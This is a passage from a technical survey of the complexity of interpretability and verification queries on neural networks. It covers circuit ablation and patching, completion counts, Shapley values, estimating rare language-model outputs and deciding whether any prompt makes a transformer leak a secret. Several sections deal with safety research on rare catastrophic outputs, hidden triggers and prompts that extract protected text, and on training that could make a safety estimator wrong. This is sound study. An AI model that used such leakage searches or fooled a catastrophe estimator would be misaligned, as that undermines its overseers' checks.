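All three queries are in NP because the set of neurons is a witness that one can check by running the altered network. For ablation, Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness with a variant of their clique network, which has a neuron for each node of a graph, a neuron for each edge, and an output neuron that fires if enough edge neurons do. In the variant, each node neuron also receives input from two more neurons, a driver that adds 1 and a blocker that subtracts 2, so every node neuron stays at 0 and the network outputs 0.

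For the graph with nodes A, B, C and D and every edge except CD, this network has 19 neurons. With $k = 3$, the output neuron subtracts 2 from the number of active edge neurons. Removing the blockers of A, B and C switches on these three node neurons and the three edge neurons between them, so the output changes to 3 − 2 = 1. Only removing a blocker can switch a node neuron on. Three removals therefore change the output only if they unblock a triangle, and in general $k$ removals change it only if the graph has a clique of $k$ nodes.

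The blockers are unnecessary for clamping. The node neurons are at 0, and clamping $k$ of them to 1 changes the output exactly when they form a clique. This requires $k \geq 4$, because a triangle has only three edges, so for $k = 3$ one could change the output by clamping any three edge neurons instead. The node neurons form the input layer here, so the query is hard even with a single hidden layer. With one hidden layer and one output neuron, all three queries are easy if only hidden neurons may change, because each change shifts the output sum by a fixed amount and one can pick the $k$ largest shifts.

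For patching, the proof uses dominating sets. A set of nodes dominates a graph if every node is in the set or has a neighbour in it. The network has one feature per node and one hidden neuron to copy each feature. For each node, an AND neuron fires if the copies for that node and its neighbours are all 1, and a NOT neuron inverts the result. The output is 1 if all the NOT neurons fire, so it is 0 on the all-ones input $x$ and 1 on the all-zeros input $y$.

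Patching one copy neuron with its value from $y$ switches off the AND neurons of its node and all that node's neighbours. The output on $x$ becomes 1 once the patched nodes dominate the graph. In the graph without the edge CD, patching the copy neuron for A is enough, because A has an edge to every other node. In a square, two copy neurons must be patched. Directly patching an AND or NOT neuron affects only one node, so it is never better than patching a copy neuron.

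This proof lets later neurons change in response to the patch, as researchers usually do. The written definition instead holds all unpatched neurons at their values from $x$. Taken literally, the definition would make the query easy for a network with one output, because only neurons in the last hidden layer could affect the output.

The smallest dominating set is harder to approximate than the smallest vertex cover, which a simple algorithm can approximate to within twice the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a patching set within any fixed multiple of the smallest, under the standard assumption that FPT, the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, which includes vertex cover, differs from W[1]. They prove the same for ablation and clamping. Restricting the search to shallow networks and small sets doesn't help either, because ablation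 and clamping are W[1]-hard and patching is W[2]-hard when the number of layers, the largest weight and $k$ are all parameters.

A set of neurons that works may be easier to find than the smallest such set. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an experiment on three small language models with two-step questions. In one example, the first step is to identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba, and the correct answer to the full question is Scar. For each question, the experimenters ran the model on the first step alone and selected 12 neurons whose values most reduced the correct answer's lead when copied into the run on the full question.

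Patching these neurons flipped the answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. The model then usually began its output with the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Each success is a valid witness for $k = 12$, but it doesn't show that 11 neurons would be too few. It also doesn't show that the neurons hold only the intermediate answer, since part of the effect was a general disruption that didn't require a matching first step.

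### Every input or some input

There are two ways to extend an ablation query to all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues ask for one set whose removal changes the output on every input:

$$\exists S\;\; \forall x:\quad [M \setminus S](x) \ne M(x).$$

Here $M \setminus S$ is the network without the neurons in $S$. The condition is strict. If the output is 0 or 1, the remaining network has to output the opposite of the original on every input. In the small network that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise, no set of hidden neurons meets it, because on the input (0, 0, 0) all the hidden neurons are already at zero and removing them can't change the output.

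Even checking whether removing a proposed set of neurons changes the output on every input is coNP-hard. Suppose neuron $u$ is always 1, and a network outputs 1 exactly when $u$ is present or neuron $v$ fires. The output is always 1 while $u$ is present, but once $u$ is removed it is 1 only when $v$ fires. Removing $u$ therefore changes the output on every input exactly when $v$ never fires, and deciding whether a neuron never fires is coNP-complete.

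Finding such a set is in $\Sigma_2^p$, and Adolfi and colleagues show that it is NP-hard. They can reuse the 19-neuron network for the hardness proof because its input neuron ignores its feature and always outputs 1, so a removal that works on one input works on all. The proof therefore doesn't capture the extra difficulty of covering different inputs. They conjecture that the gap between local and global sufficient circuits also exists for other queries, but it remains open whether global ablation, clamping or patching is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

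The weaker global query asks for a set whose removal changes the output on at least one input:

$$\exists S\;\; \exists x:\quad [M \setminus S](x) \ne M(x).$$

The two "there is" quantifiers merge, so the witness is a set of neurons together with an input. The query is NP-complete, as it is for a single given input. In the small network, removing neuron $a$ passes this test because it changes the output on (1, 1, 0). For patching, the weaker version is trivial because $y$ itself is an input that produces the target output, whichever neurons one patches.

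Merging the quantifiers keeps a query in NP only if the witness has a short description, which a set of neurons always has but a set of altered weights may lack. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers faults that shift the weights by limited amounts. Deciding whether some shift and some input together cause a failure is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems reducible to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger. Polynomials arise because altered weights in successive layers multiply each other. If only one weight can change, there are no such products, and the exact complexity is unknown.

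### Neurons that every sufficient circuit needs

Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons a necessary circuit if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Input and output neurons don't count as shared, because every circuit contains them. Removing a necessary circuit always changes the output, since otherwise the remaining neurons would form a sufficient circuit containing none of the removed ones.

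But removing a set can change the output even if the set isn't necessary. In the toy network of six components combined by XOR, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both equal $x_1$ and cancel each other. If $x_1 = 1$, removing $v_2$ alone changes the output, and removing $v_3$ as well restores it. $v_2$ is not necessary, because $v_1$ is a sufficient circuit by itself.

An ablation set for one input is quick to check by running the network without it. A necessary circuit is harder to check because it has to overlap with every sufficient circuit, and there may be exponentially many. The query therefore has two alternating quantifiers even for a single input:

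$$\exists N\;\; \forall C:\quad C(x) = M(x) \;\Rightarrow\; N \cap C \ne \emptyset.$$

This puts the necessary-circuit problem in $\Sigma_2^p$. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard by a reduction from the hitting set problem, which asks for a small set that shares an element with every set in a collection. For example, suppose the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The corresponding network has 11 neurons, with an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each of the six elements and an AND neuron for each of the three sets. It outputs 1 if any AND neuron fires, so a sufficient circuit needs one AND neuron and all the elements of its set. No single hidden neuron is in all of these circuits, but each circuit contains the neuron for element 2 or element 4, so the smallest necessary circuit has two neurons. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a necessary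 circuit within a fixed multiple of the smallest size.

For all inputs, the paper contains two definitions. In the appendix, the set must, for every input, overlap with every circuit that matches the network on that input. This adds only another "for all", so the query stays in $\Sigma_2^p$, as Adolfi and colleagues state. The main text asks for less, because the set only has to overlap with circuits that match the network on all inputs. A circuit may then avoid the set if it fails on at least one input, and this adds a third quantifier:

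$$\exists N\;\; \forall C\;\; \exists x:\quad N \cap C \ne \emptyset \;\text{ or }\; C(x) \ne M(x).$$

A direct reading of that formula places the query one level above $\Sigma_2^p$, and the paper gives no argument that the query is in $\Sigma_2^p$ itself. Both versions are NP-hard.

### How many removals the output can survive

A network is $k$-robust on an input relative to a set $H$ of its neurons if removing any $k$ or fewer neurons from $H$ leaves the output unchanged. For example, the original 11-neuron clique network outputs 1 on the input 1 as long as at least three of its five edge neurons fire, so it is 2-robust relative to the edge neurons. It isn't 1-robust relative to all its hidden neurons, because removing the neuron for A silences three edge neurons.

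If $H$ is the whole network, robustness is the opposite of ablation. The largest $k$ for which the network is robust is one less than the size of the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Deciding robustness on a given input is therefore coNP-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues show that even estimating the largest $k$ to within a fixed number of neurons is intractable unless P = NP.

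The query is manageable if $H$ is small. A set of 20 neurons has 1,048,576 subsets, so a machine running a million forward passes a second can test them all in about a second. A larger network needs more compute per pass but the same number of passes. A researcher who suspects that a few neurons compensate for each other's removal can therefore check this exactly by testing every subset.

For all inputs, Adolfi and colleagues place the query in $\Pi_2^p$ and prove that it is coNP-hard. Their definition allows a tighter bound, because both of its quantifiers are universal:

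$$\forall x\;\; \forall H' \subseteq H,\; |H'| \le k:\quad [M \setminus H'](x) = M(x).$$

One input and one set of removed neurons are enough to disprove robustness, and checking them takes two forward passes, so the query is in coNP. Given the hardness proof, it is coNP-complete. It is the complement of the weaker global ablation query, which is NP-complete.

A small $H$ makes the global query easier only if the number of features is also small. With 20 neurons and 10 features, there are about a billion combinations to run. Adolfi and colleagues list the case of small $H$ and many features as open, but a reduction from the firing query settles it. A network that outputs 1 exactly when $v$ fires is 1-robust relative to $v$ alone if and only if $v$ never fires, so the query is coNP-hard even if $H$ contains one neuron.

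### Queries that stay cheap

In neuroscience, a "gnostic" or "grandmother" neuron is a cell that responds to one concept, such as a particular person. Adolfi and colleagues take one list of inputs that show the concept and another of inputs that don't, then look for neurons in a network that reach a threshold on every input in the first list and on none in the second. With 500 inputs in each list, 1,000 forward passes are enough to test all the neurons in the network.

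The query remains tractable if each neuron must also affect the output when silenced or activated, because one can individually test the neurons that passed. It would become hard if the neurons only had to affect the output as a group, since one would again have to search through sets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues leave the global version open. It would require a rule for deciding which of all possible inputs show the concept, and ruling out a false alarm for even one neuron would resemble the firing query.

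Finding neurons to patch also becomes tractable if the set may be larger than necessary. The task is then to find a set that produces the output for $y$ on every input in a list, and one neuron in that set, called the breaking point, without which the patch fails on at least one of those inputs. Patching every hidden neuron succeeds, and patching none fails unless every listed input already gives the target output, so the binary search used for sufficient circuits works here too. For 10,000 neurons, the search needs about 14 tests, each with one forward pass per listed input.

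The order in which the search adds neurons again affects the result. In the dominating-set network for the graph without the edge CD, suppose the search adds the copy neurons in the order C, D, A, B and then the other hidden neurons. Patching C alone fails because the AND neuron for D still fires. Patching C and D succeeds, so the search returns C and D, with D as the breaking point, although patching A alone would have been enough.

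## How often something happens across inputs

We have to ask what share of inputs a neuron fires on, not just whether it ever fires, to distinguish a neuron that fires on half of all inputs from one that fires on one in a trillion. The same change from "whether" to "how often" turned sufficient reasons into sets that only have to settle the output with a given probability. If all inputs are equally likely, this probability is what Bassan and colleagues call the completion count. The local count $c(S, f, x)$ is the share of ways to fill in the features outside $S$ that leave the output on $x$ unchanged, and the global count $c(S, f)$ is its average over all inputs $x$.

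The switch network outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), holding $x_2$ at 1 preserves the output in three of the four settings of $x_1$ and $x_3$, so the local count for {2} is 3/4. Its global count is 5/8.

Bassan and colleagues report that both counts are #P-complete for perceptrons and MLPs, and that both take polynomial time for decision diagrams. For perceptrons this is a large jump from the easy local check, which needs only the lowest and highest sums, while the count depends on all the sums in between. For the perceptron with weights 3, 5, 9 and ½ and a threshold of 12¼, five of the 16 inputs reach the threshold, and the two extreme sums, 0 and 17½, don't reveal that number. (If the weights are small whole numbers, a table that records how many inputs reach each sum gives the count quickly, as it does for subset-sum.)

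### Why one input and all inputs cost the same

Extending a counting query to every input makes it neither harder nor easier. Yes-or-no queries became harder when the extension added an alternating quantifier, and easier when it left only one candidate set of features. The local count is a sum over completions, and averaging over $x$ only adds a second sum. The two merge into one sum over pairs $(x, z)$, and checking a pair takes two forward passes, so the global count stays in #P. It doesn't become easier because there is no search over sets to shortcut and no single input that decides the answer.

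A small construction shows how to recover a local count from a global one. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which a network outputs 1. With no features held fixed, the local count for any input is $p$ or $1 - p$. Now add a feature $y$ and build the network "$f$ and $y$", which outputs 1 on a share $q = p/2$ of its inputs. With no features held fixed, its global count is the probability that two random inputs give the same output:

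$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2.$$

Since $q$ is at most ½, this number determines $q$ and therefore $p$. For the switch network, the global count is 0.625, which gives $q = 1/4$ and $p = 1/2$.

Both counts are easy to compute for decision trees. For the local count, we add up the shares of completions that reach each leaf with the right output, and for the global count, we do the same with pairs of leaves. The local count is also easy to compute for diagrams whose branches merge. Starting at the bottom, we calculate the share of completions that lead from each node to output 1. This is the average of the shares for the node's two branches or, if the node tests a fixed feature, the share for the branch that matches the fixed value.

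The global count for merging diagrams is another matter, and here the polynomial-time result can't hold unless P = NP. Take a 3-CNF formula and give each occurrence of a variable its own feature. A small diagram $g$ reads these features variable by variable and outputs 1 if all copies of each variable agree. Another small diagram $h$ reads them clause by clause and outputs 1 if every clause is true. Put a new feature $r$ on top that chooses between $g$ and $h$. No path tests a feature twice, so this is a diagram of the permitted kind. If $S$ contains every feature except $r$, the output can change only when $r$ does, and then only if $g$ and $h$ disagree:

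$$c(S, f) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \Pr[g = h], \qquad \Pr[g = h] = 1 - p_g - p_h + 2\Pr[g = h = 1].$$

We can easily compute $p_g$ and $p_h$, the shares of inputs on which each diagram outputs 1, so we can use the global count to work out how often both output 1. Both output 1 exactly when the copies agree and satisfy the formula. Merging diagrams therefore have a gap between the local and the global count, but perceptrons, MLPs and trees do not.

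### What random inputs can settle

Exact counting is rarely necessary, and a rough count is cheap. Suppose we draw $N$ inputs at random and record how often the event happens. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the probability that the recorded share is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

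Estimating a frequency to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence takes about 26,500 inputs. The formula doesn't include the number of features or neurons, so a larger network makes each forward pass slower but doesn't require more inputs. Using 72,600 inputs, less than three times as many, reduces the risk of an error above 0.01 to one in a million. Estimating the frequency to within 0.001 instead of 0.01 takes 100 times as many inputs at the same confidence.

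This works for both the local and the global completion count, but each sample for the global count needs a random pair $(x, z)$ and so two forward passes. Both counts require a way to draw inputs with the features in $S$ held fixed, which is easy if the features are independent. If they are not, and all we have is a dataset, there may be only a handful of recorded inputs that match $x$ on ten chosen features.

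Sampling is much less informative about rare events. If an event has probability $p$, then $N$ samples all miss it with probability $(1 - p)^N$, which falls below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$. So if the event never appears in $N$ samples, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below about $3/N$, but not that it is zero. The table assumes a million forward passes a second. Its last column assumes a network with 40 yes-or-no features that misbehaves on exactly one of its $2^{40}$ inputs.

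| Samples | Time | Highest rate compatible with no hits | Chance of finding the one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 second | 3 in a million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 billion | 17 minutes | 3 in a billion | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 trillion | 12 days | 3 in a trillion | 60 percent |

Sampling doesn't conflict with #P-hardness, because an estimate within 0.01 of the true share can't distinguish zero from $2^{-40}$. An estimate guaranteed to be within, say, 50 percent of the true share would be zero if the neuron never fires and positive otherwise. A fast method with that guarantee would therefore decide whether a neuron ever fires, which is NP-hard.

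### Shapley values

Instead of asking how well a set of features settles the output, we can divide the credit for the output among the features. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others vary at random. The Shapley value of a feature, a notion from the theory of cooperative games, comes from fixing the features one after another and recording how much $v$ changes when it is this feature's turn, averaged over all orders:

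$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

For the switch network on (1, 1, 1), with all inputs equally likely, the values are 0 for $x_1$, 3/8 for $x_2$ and 1/8 for $x_3$. They add up to 1/2, which is the output on this input (1) minus the average output (1/2). Feature 1 has a value of 0, although it belongs to the sufficient reason {1, 2}, because fixing it raises the average output when only $x_2$ is already fixed and lowers it by the same amount when only $x_3$ is.

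The values add up to $f(x) - p$ for every network, so a fast way to compute them all would also compute $p$ quickly. Computing them all is therefore #P-hard for perceptrons and MLPs. Computing a single value can also be hard. In the network "$g$ and $y$", on an input with $y = 1$, the value of $y$ is above zero exactly when some input makes $g$ output 1, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard when $g$ is an MLP.

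Shapley values can be computed efficiently for two kinds of model if the features are independent. For a plain weighted sum without a threshold, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value in $x$ and its average value. For a decision tree, it is a sum of contributions from the leaves with output 1. Each leaf's contribution depends only on the features on its path, which either match $x$ or don't, so the sum over exponentially many feature sets reduces to a manageable calculation.

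The problem stays hard for MLPs even with the simplest distribution, a single reference input. Features outside $S$ take their values from the reference, so computing $v(S)$ takes one forward pass, but the sum still runs over all sets. If $x$ is all ones and the reference is all zeros, varying $S$ produces every possible input, and in "$g$ and $y$" the value of $y$ is again above zero exactly when $g$ outputs 1 on some input.

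A global version of these values can use the global completion count $c(S, f)$ as $v(S)$, so that a feature gets credit for making the output more predictable. Averaging the local values over all inputs would instead give every feature zero when the features are independent, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. With the completion count, $x_1$ gets 1/8 in the switch network and the other two features get 3/16 each. The values add up to $2p(1 - p)$, which is as informative as the global count, so computing them is #P-hard for perceptrons and MLPs. For trees with independent features, it takes polynomial time, as in the local case.

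Sampling works here too. Each sample uses a random order and random values for the free features, and we measure the change when feature $i$ becomes fixed. Because this change lies between −1 and 1, an error of at most 0.01 with 99 percent confidence takes about 106,000 samples, four times as many as for a quantity between 0 and 1.

### Rare outputs of language models

Rare failures matter if a model runs on far more inputs after release than its developers could test, or if someone searches for the inputs that cause them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to show up in a sample. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words)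 and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Wu and Hilton asked how often a particular target token gets the highest score when the input is a series of random tokens.

Wu and Hilton used eight distributions of inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, Python tokens that end with a colon, and English words. In all of them, the token at each position is independent of the others. For each distribution and model, they ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to obtain reference probabilities. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They compared four methods of two types, each limited to $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

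**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, which favours inputs likely to produce the target, and corrects for this by weighting each hit:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{hit}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{hit}]\Big].$$

In the example with one trigger among $2^{40}$ inputs, if we knew which value of each feature to favor and drew it with probability 0.9, about one sample in 68 would hit the trigger. Giving each hit a small weight would then bring the average down to the true value, $2^{-40}$. Wu and Hilton choose which tokens to favor using gradients, which measure how the target's logit responds to a change in each token. Their ITGIS method adjusts every position separately. Their MHIS method takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work only together.

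**Activation extrapolation** runs the network on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The simplest version, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one. A more elaborate version, QLD, splits the activation vector just before the logits into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial samples. Sorting the first parts lets QLD count the combinations that produce the target without checking each one.

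Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to stronger interactions between tokens in the larger models.

That ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton's score penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Because many estimates were zero, they first adjusted each method's estimate for a token using a curve fitted to the known answers for the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have these answers in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions with a score that stays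 finite at zero, which needs no adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. QLD never returned zero for this reason, but its estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method, GA-AMLS, which splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the survivors, moves the copies by small random steps and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If half survive each time, a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 rounds. With roughly equal penalties for high and low estimates, GA-AMLS beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties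 for low estimates, QLD did better because it errs toward high ones.

Part of the remaining scatter comes from noise in the reference values. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was small compared with the differences between tokens, except among the rarest tokens.

Neither type of method proves that an event never happens. Importance sampling can miss the inputs that matter, and extrapolation can give a positive probability to an event that never happens. In the network from the first section, neurons $a$ and $b$ are each 1 on a quarter of the inputs but never together, so treating them as independent would give neuron $c$ a firing rate of 1/16 instead of zero. QLD removes the correlation between its two parts, which would avoid the error in this case, but uncorrelated quantities can still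 depend on each other. GA-AMLS draws its activation vectors from a fitted distribution, and some of those vectors may not correspond to any input.

Wu and Hilton consider extrapolation the more promising direction, even though it performed worse in their experiments. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can find an input for a given output. Importance sampling fails here because it relies on finding such inputs, but treating the output as a random string of 256 bits gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the probability of a given output. Their experiments cover only single tokens and independent inputs, and they point out that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the outside world.

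### Estimates that need no samples

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since made beating random sampling its main goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure can help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and we know from the structure that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating it directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

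The centre conjectures that something like this is always possible. Under its matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's list of weights, but people need not be able to understand it. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term with no formal definition yet. Roughly, it means that the algorithm deduces the estimate from the network's structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. For example, suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 of the $2^n$ inputs and gets 1 each time. It should answer $100/2^n$, whereas sampling would answer 1.

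The centre's clearest success so far has been on MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them. They describe the values in each layer by their means, covariances and, for more accuracy, higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. From these they calculate the same statistics for the next layer. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its value after the ReLU has a mean of about 0.399. In a wide layer, each sum has many small terms, so a few statistics describe it well.

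For networks with a fixed number of layers and $n$ neurons in each, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLU networks. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

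The advantage was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that the threshold's input exceeded 3. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. Their method's relative error was under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

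This is consistent with the hardness of counting, because the guarantee is an average over random weights, while #P-hardness concerns the worst networks. Trained weights are neither random nor chosen to make counting as hard as possible. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less well than ordinary training with samples. They suspect that the estimates become less reliable once the weights stop being random. For trained networks, they expect to need a record of the training process, which an algorithm could use to separate the structure training added from the remaining randomness.

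The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, which can lower the estimate by making it wrong as well as by making the model safer.

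## Whether any prompt makes a transformer give a certain output

A transformer turns each token of its prompt into a vector and then lets the positions exchange information through a step called attention. For each pair of positions $i$ and $j$, an attention head computes a score $s_{ij}$ from their vectors. Position $i$ then receives a weighted average of the values $v_j$ that the head computes at the other positions and at $i$ itself:

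$$a_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

This way of turning scores into weights is called softmax. A layer can have several heads, and an MLP usually processes each position's vector afterwards. In most language models, masking stops positions from attending to later ones. The last position can still attend to the whole prompt, and its vector determines the next token.

Finding the next token for one prompt takes one forward pass. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so a prompt ten times as long needs a hundred times as many scores, which is still polynomial. The global query asks whether any prompt at all leads to a stated output, such as a password the model should keep secret. Theorists usually reduce the output to yes or no and say that the transformer accepts a prompt if the output is yes. The difficulty of the query depends mainly on how long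 the prompt may be and how precise the numbers are:

| Prompt length | Precision of the numbers | Does the transformer accept any prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Low enough for a fast forward pass | NP-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed | Decidable in the cases studied, EXPSPACE-complete for one kind of attention |
| Unlimited | Grows with the prompt | Undecidable, even with two layers |

EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the length of the input. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however much time and memory it has.

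### Prompts with a length limit

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and trying them all at a million forward passes a second would take about $3 \times 10^{33}$ years. The query is in NP if the prompt is not much longer than the description of the query, because a prompt that produces the output is a witness that one forward pass can check. But if the length limit is written as an ordinary number, seven digits are enough to allow a million tokens, so the witness can be exponentially longer than the query. The same argument then only places the query in NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponentially long witnesses.

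Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, avoid this problem by counting the limit in tokens. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt makes a model leak protected text, and coNP-complete to decide whether no prompt does. Their general proof allows any model that runs in polynomial time. The hardness is not surprising for a transformer, because its MLPs can already encode logical formulas. It is less obvious whether attention alone is hard to analyse.

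A single head that reads the tokens directly is easy. Suppose the last token is fixed, so that each possible token at position $i$ has a known positive weight $b_i$ and value $v_i$, and the transformer accepts if the weighted average plus a constant $\beta$ is positive. Multiplying by the sum of the weights gives an equivalent condition:

$$\sum_i b_i\,(v_i + \beta) > 0.$$

Each position now contributes separately, so we can choose the best token for each one, as we did with the features of a first-layer neuron. For example, suppose $\beta = -\tfrac12$, token x has weight 1 and value 1, and token y has weight 4 and value 0. Each x adds ½ to the sum and each y subtracts 2. If the prompt has to end in y, the transformer accepts it with five x's before the y but not with four.

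With two heads, the condition contains two fractions, and clearing both denominators produces products of sums, so the best token for one position depends on the tokens at the others. Feng and Stiller prove that ruling out every prompt is coNP-complete for two heads, although their proof may involve exponentially small differences between acceptance and rejection.

Two layers with one head each are also enough for coNP-completeness, and here the differences can be larger. The proof uses the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with at least a given number of edges between them. The free tokens in a fixed template assign the nodes to groups. The first layer summarises each potential edge, and the second adds up the summaries and compares the total with a threshold. This transformer has no MLPs, so the hardness comes from attention alone.

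The easy case also covers transformers whose earlier layers attend only to short windows of neighbouring tokens, followed by one head that attends to the whole prompt. Feng and Stiller give an algorithm that moves along the prompt and keeps track of the last $R - 1$ tokens, where $R$ is the number of tokens that can influence one position before the final head. It runs in polynomial time if the vocabulary is fixed and $R$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the algorithm has to consider 2.5 billion combinations for $R = 3$ and about $2 \times 10^{42}$ for $R = 10$.

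People who write prompts often want one instruction that works for many inputs. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single instruction of limited length, placed before each input on a list, can make a transformer give all the desired outputs. Having a list instead of one input adds little to the difficulty, because checking a proposed instruction takes one forward pass per input.

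### Unlimited prompts and growing precision

Without a length limit, we can still try all prompts in order of length, but the search never ends if no prompt is accepted. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proved that, for the kind of transformers that theorists commonly study, no algorithm can always finish and correctly answer whether an accepted prompt exists. The proof needed elaborate positional encodings, which are numbers that represent each token's position. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved the same for transformers with two layers of softmax attention and no positional encodings or masking.

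Such a transformer can't tell in which order the tokens come, but it can count them. Take a prompt of $n$ tokens with $x$ a's and $y$ b's, followed by an end marker. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives a plain average, so the first layer can compute the shares $x/(n+1)$, $y/(n+1)$ and $1/(n+1)$ at every position. An MLP then keeps the first share at the positions with an a and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Averaging again in the second layer gives

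$$\frac{x}{n+1} \cdot \frac{x}{n+1} = \frac{x^2}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The transformer can compute $y^2$ and the constant 1 over the same denominator, and so test whether the counts solve an equation such as

$$x^2 - 61y^2 = 1.$$

The transformer tests whether $x^2 - 61y^2 = 1$, where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of a's and b's in the prompt, by checking that $x^2 - 61y^2 - 1$ is greater than −1 and less than 1. Because the counts are whole numbers, the expression must then be zero. If the prompt must also contain at least one b, the shortest accepted prompts have 1,766,319,049 a's and 226,153,980 b's, a total of almost two billion tokens.

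We know this example has a solution, but no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem in the negative. We can rewrite any such equation as a system of quadratic equations, so two layers are enough to test a proposed solution. An algorithm that decided whether a transformer accepts at least one prompt would therefore decide whether the equation has a solution. One layer of plain averaging is not enough for this proof.

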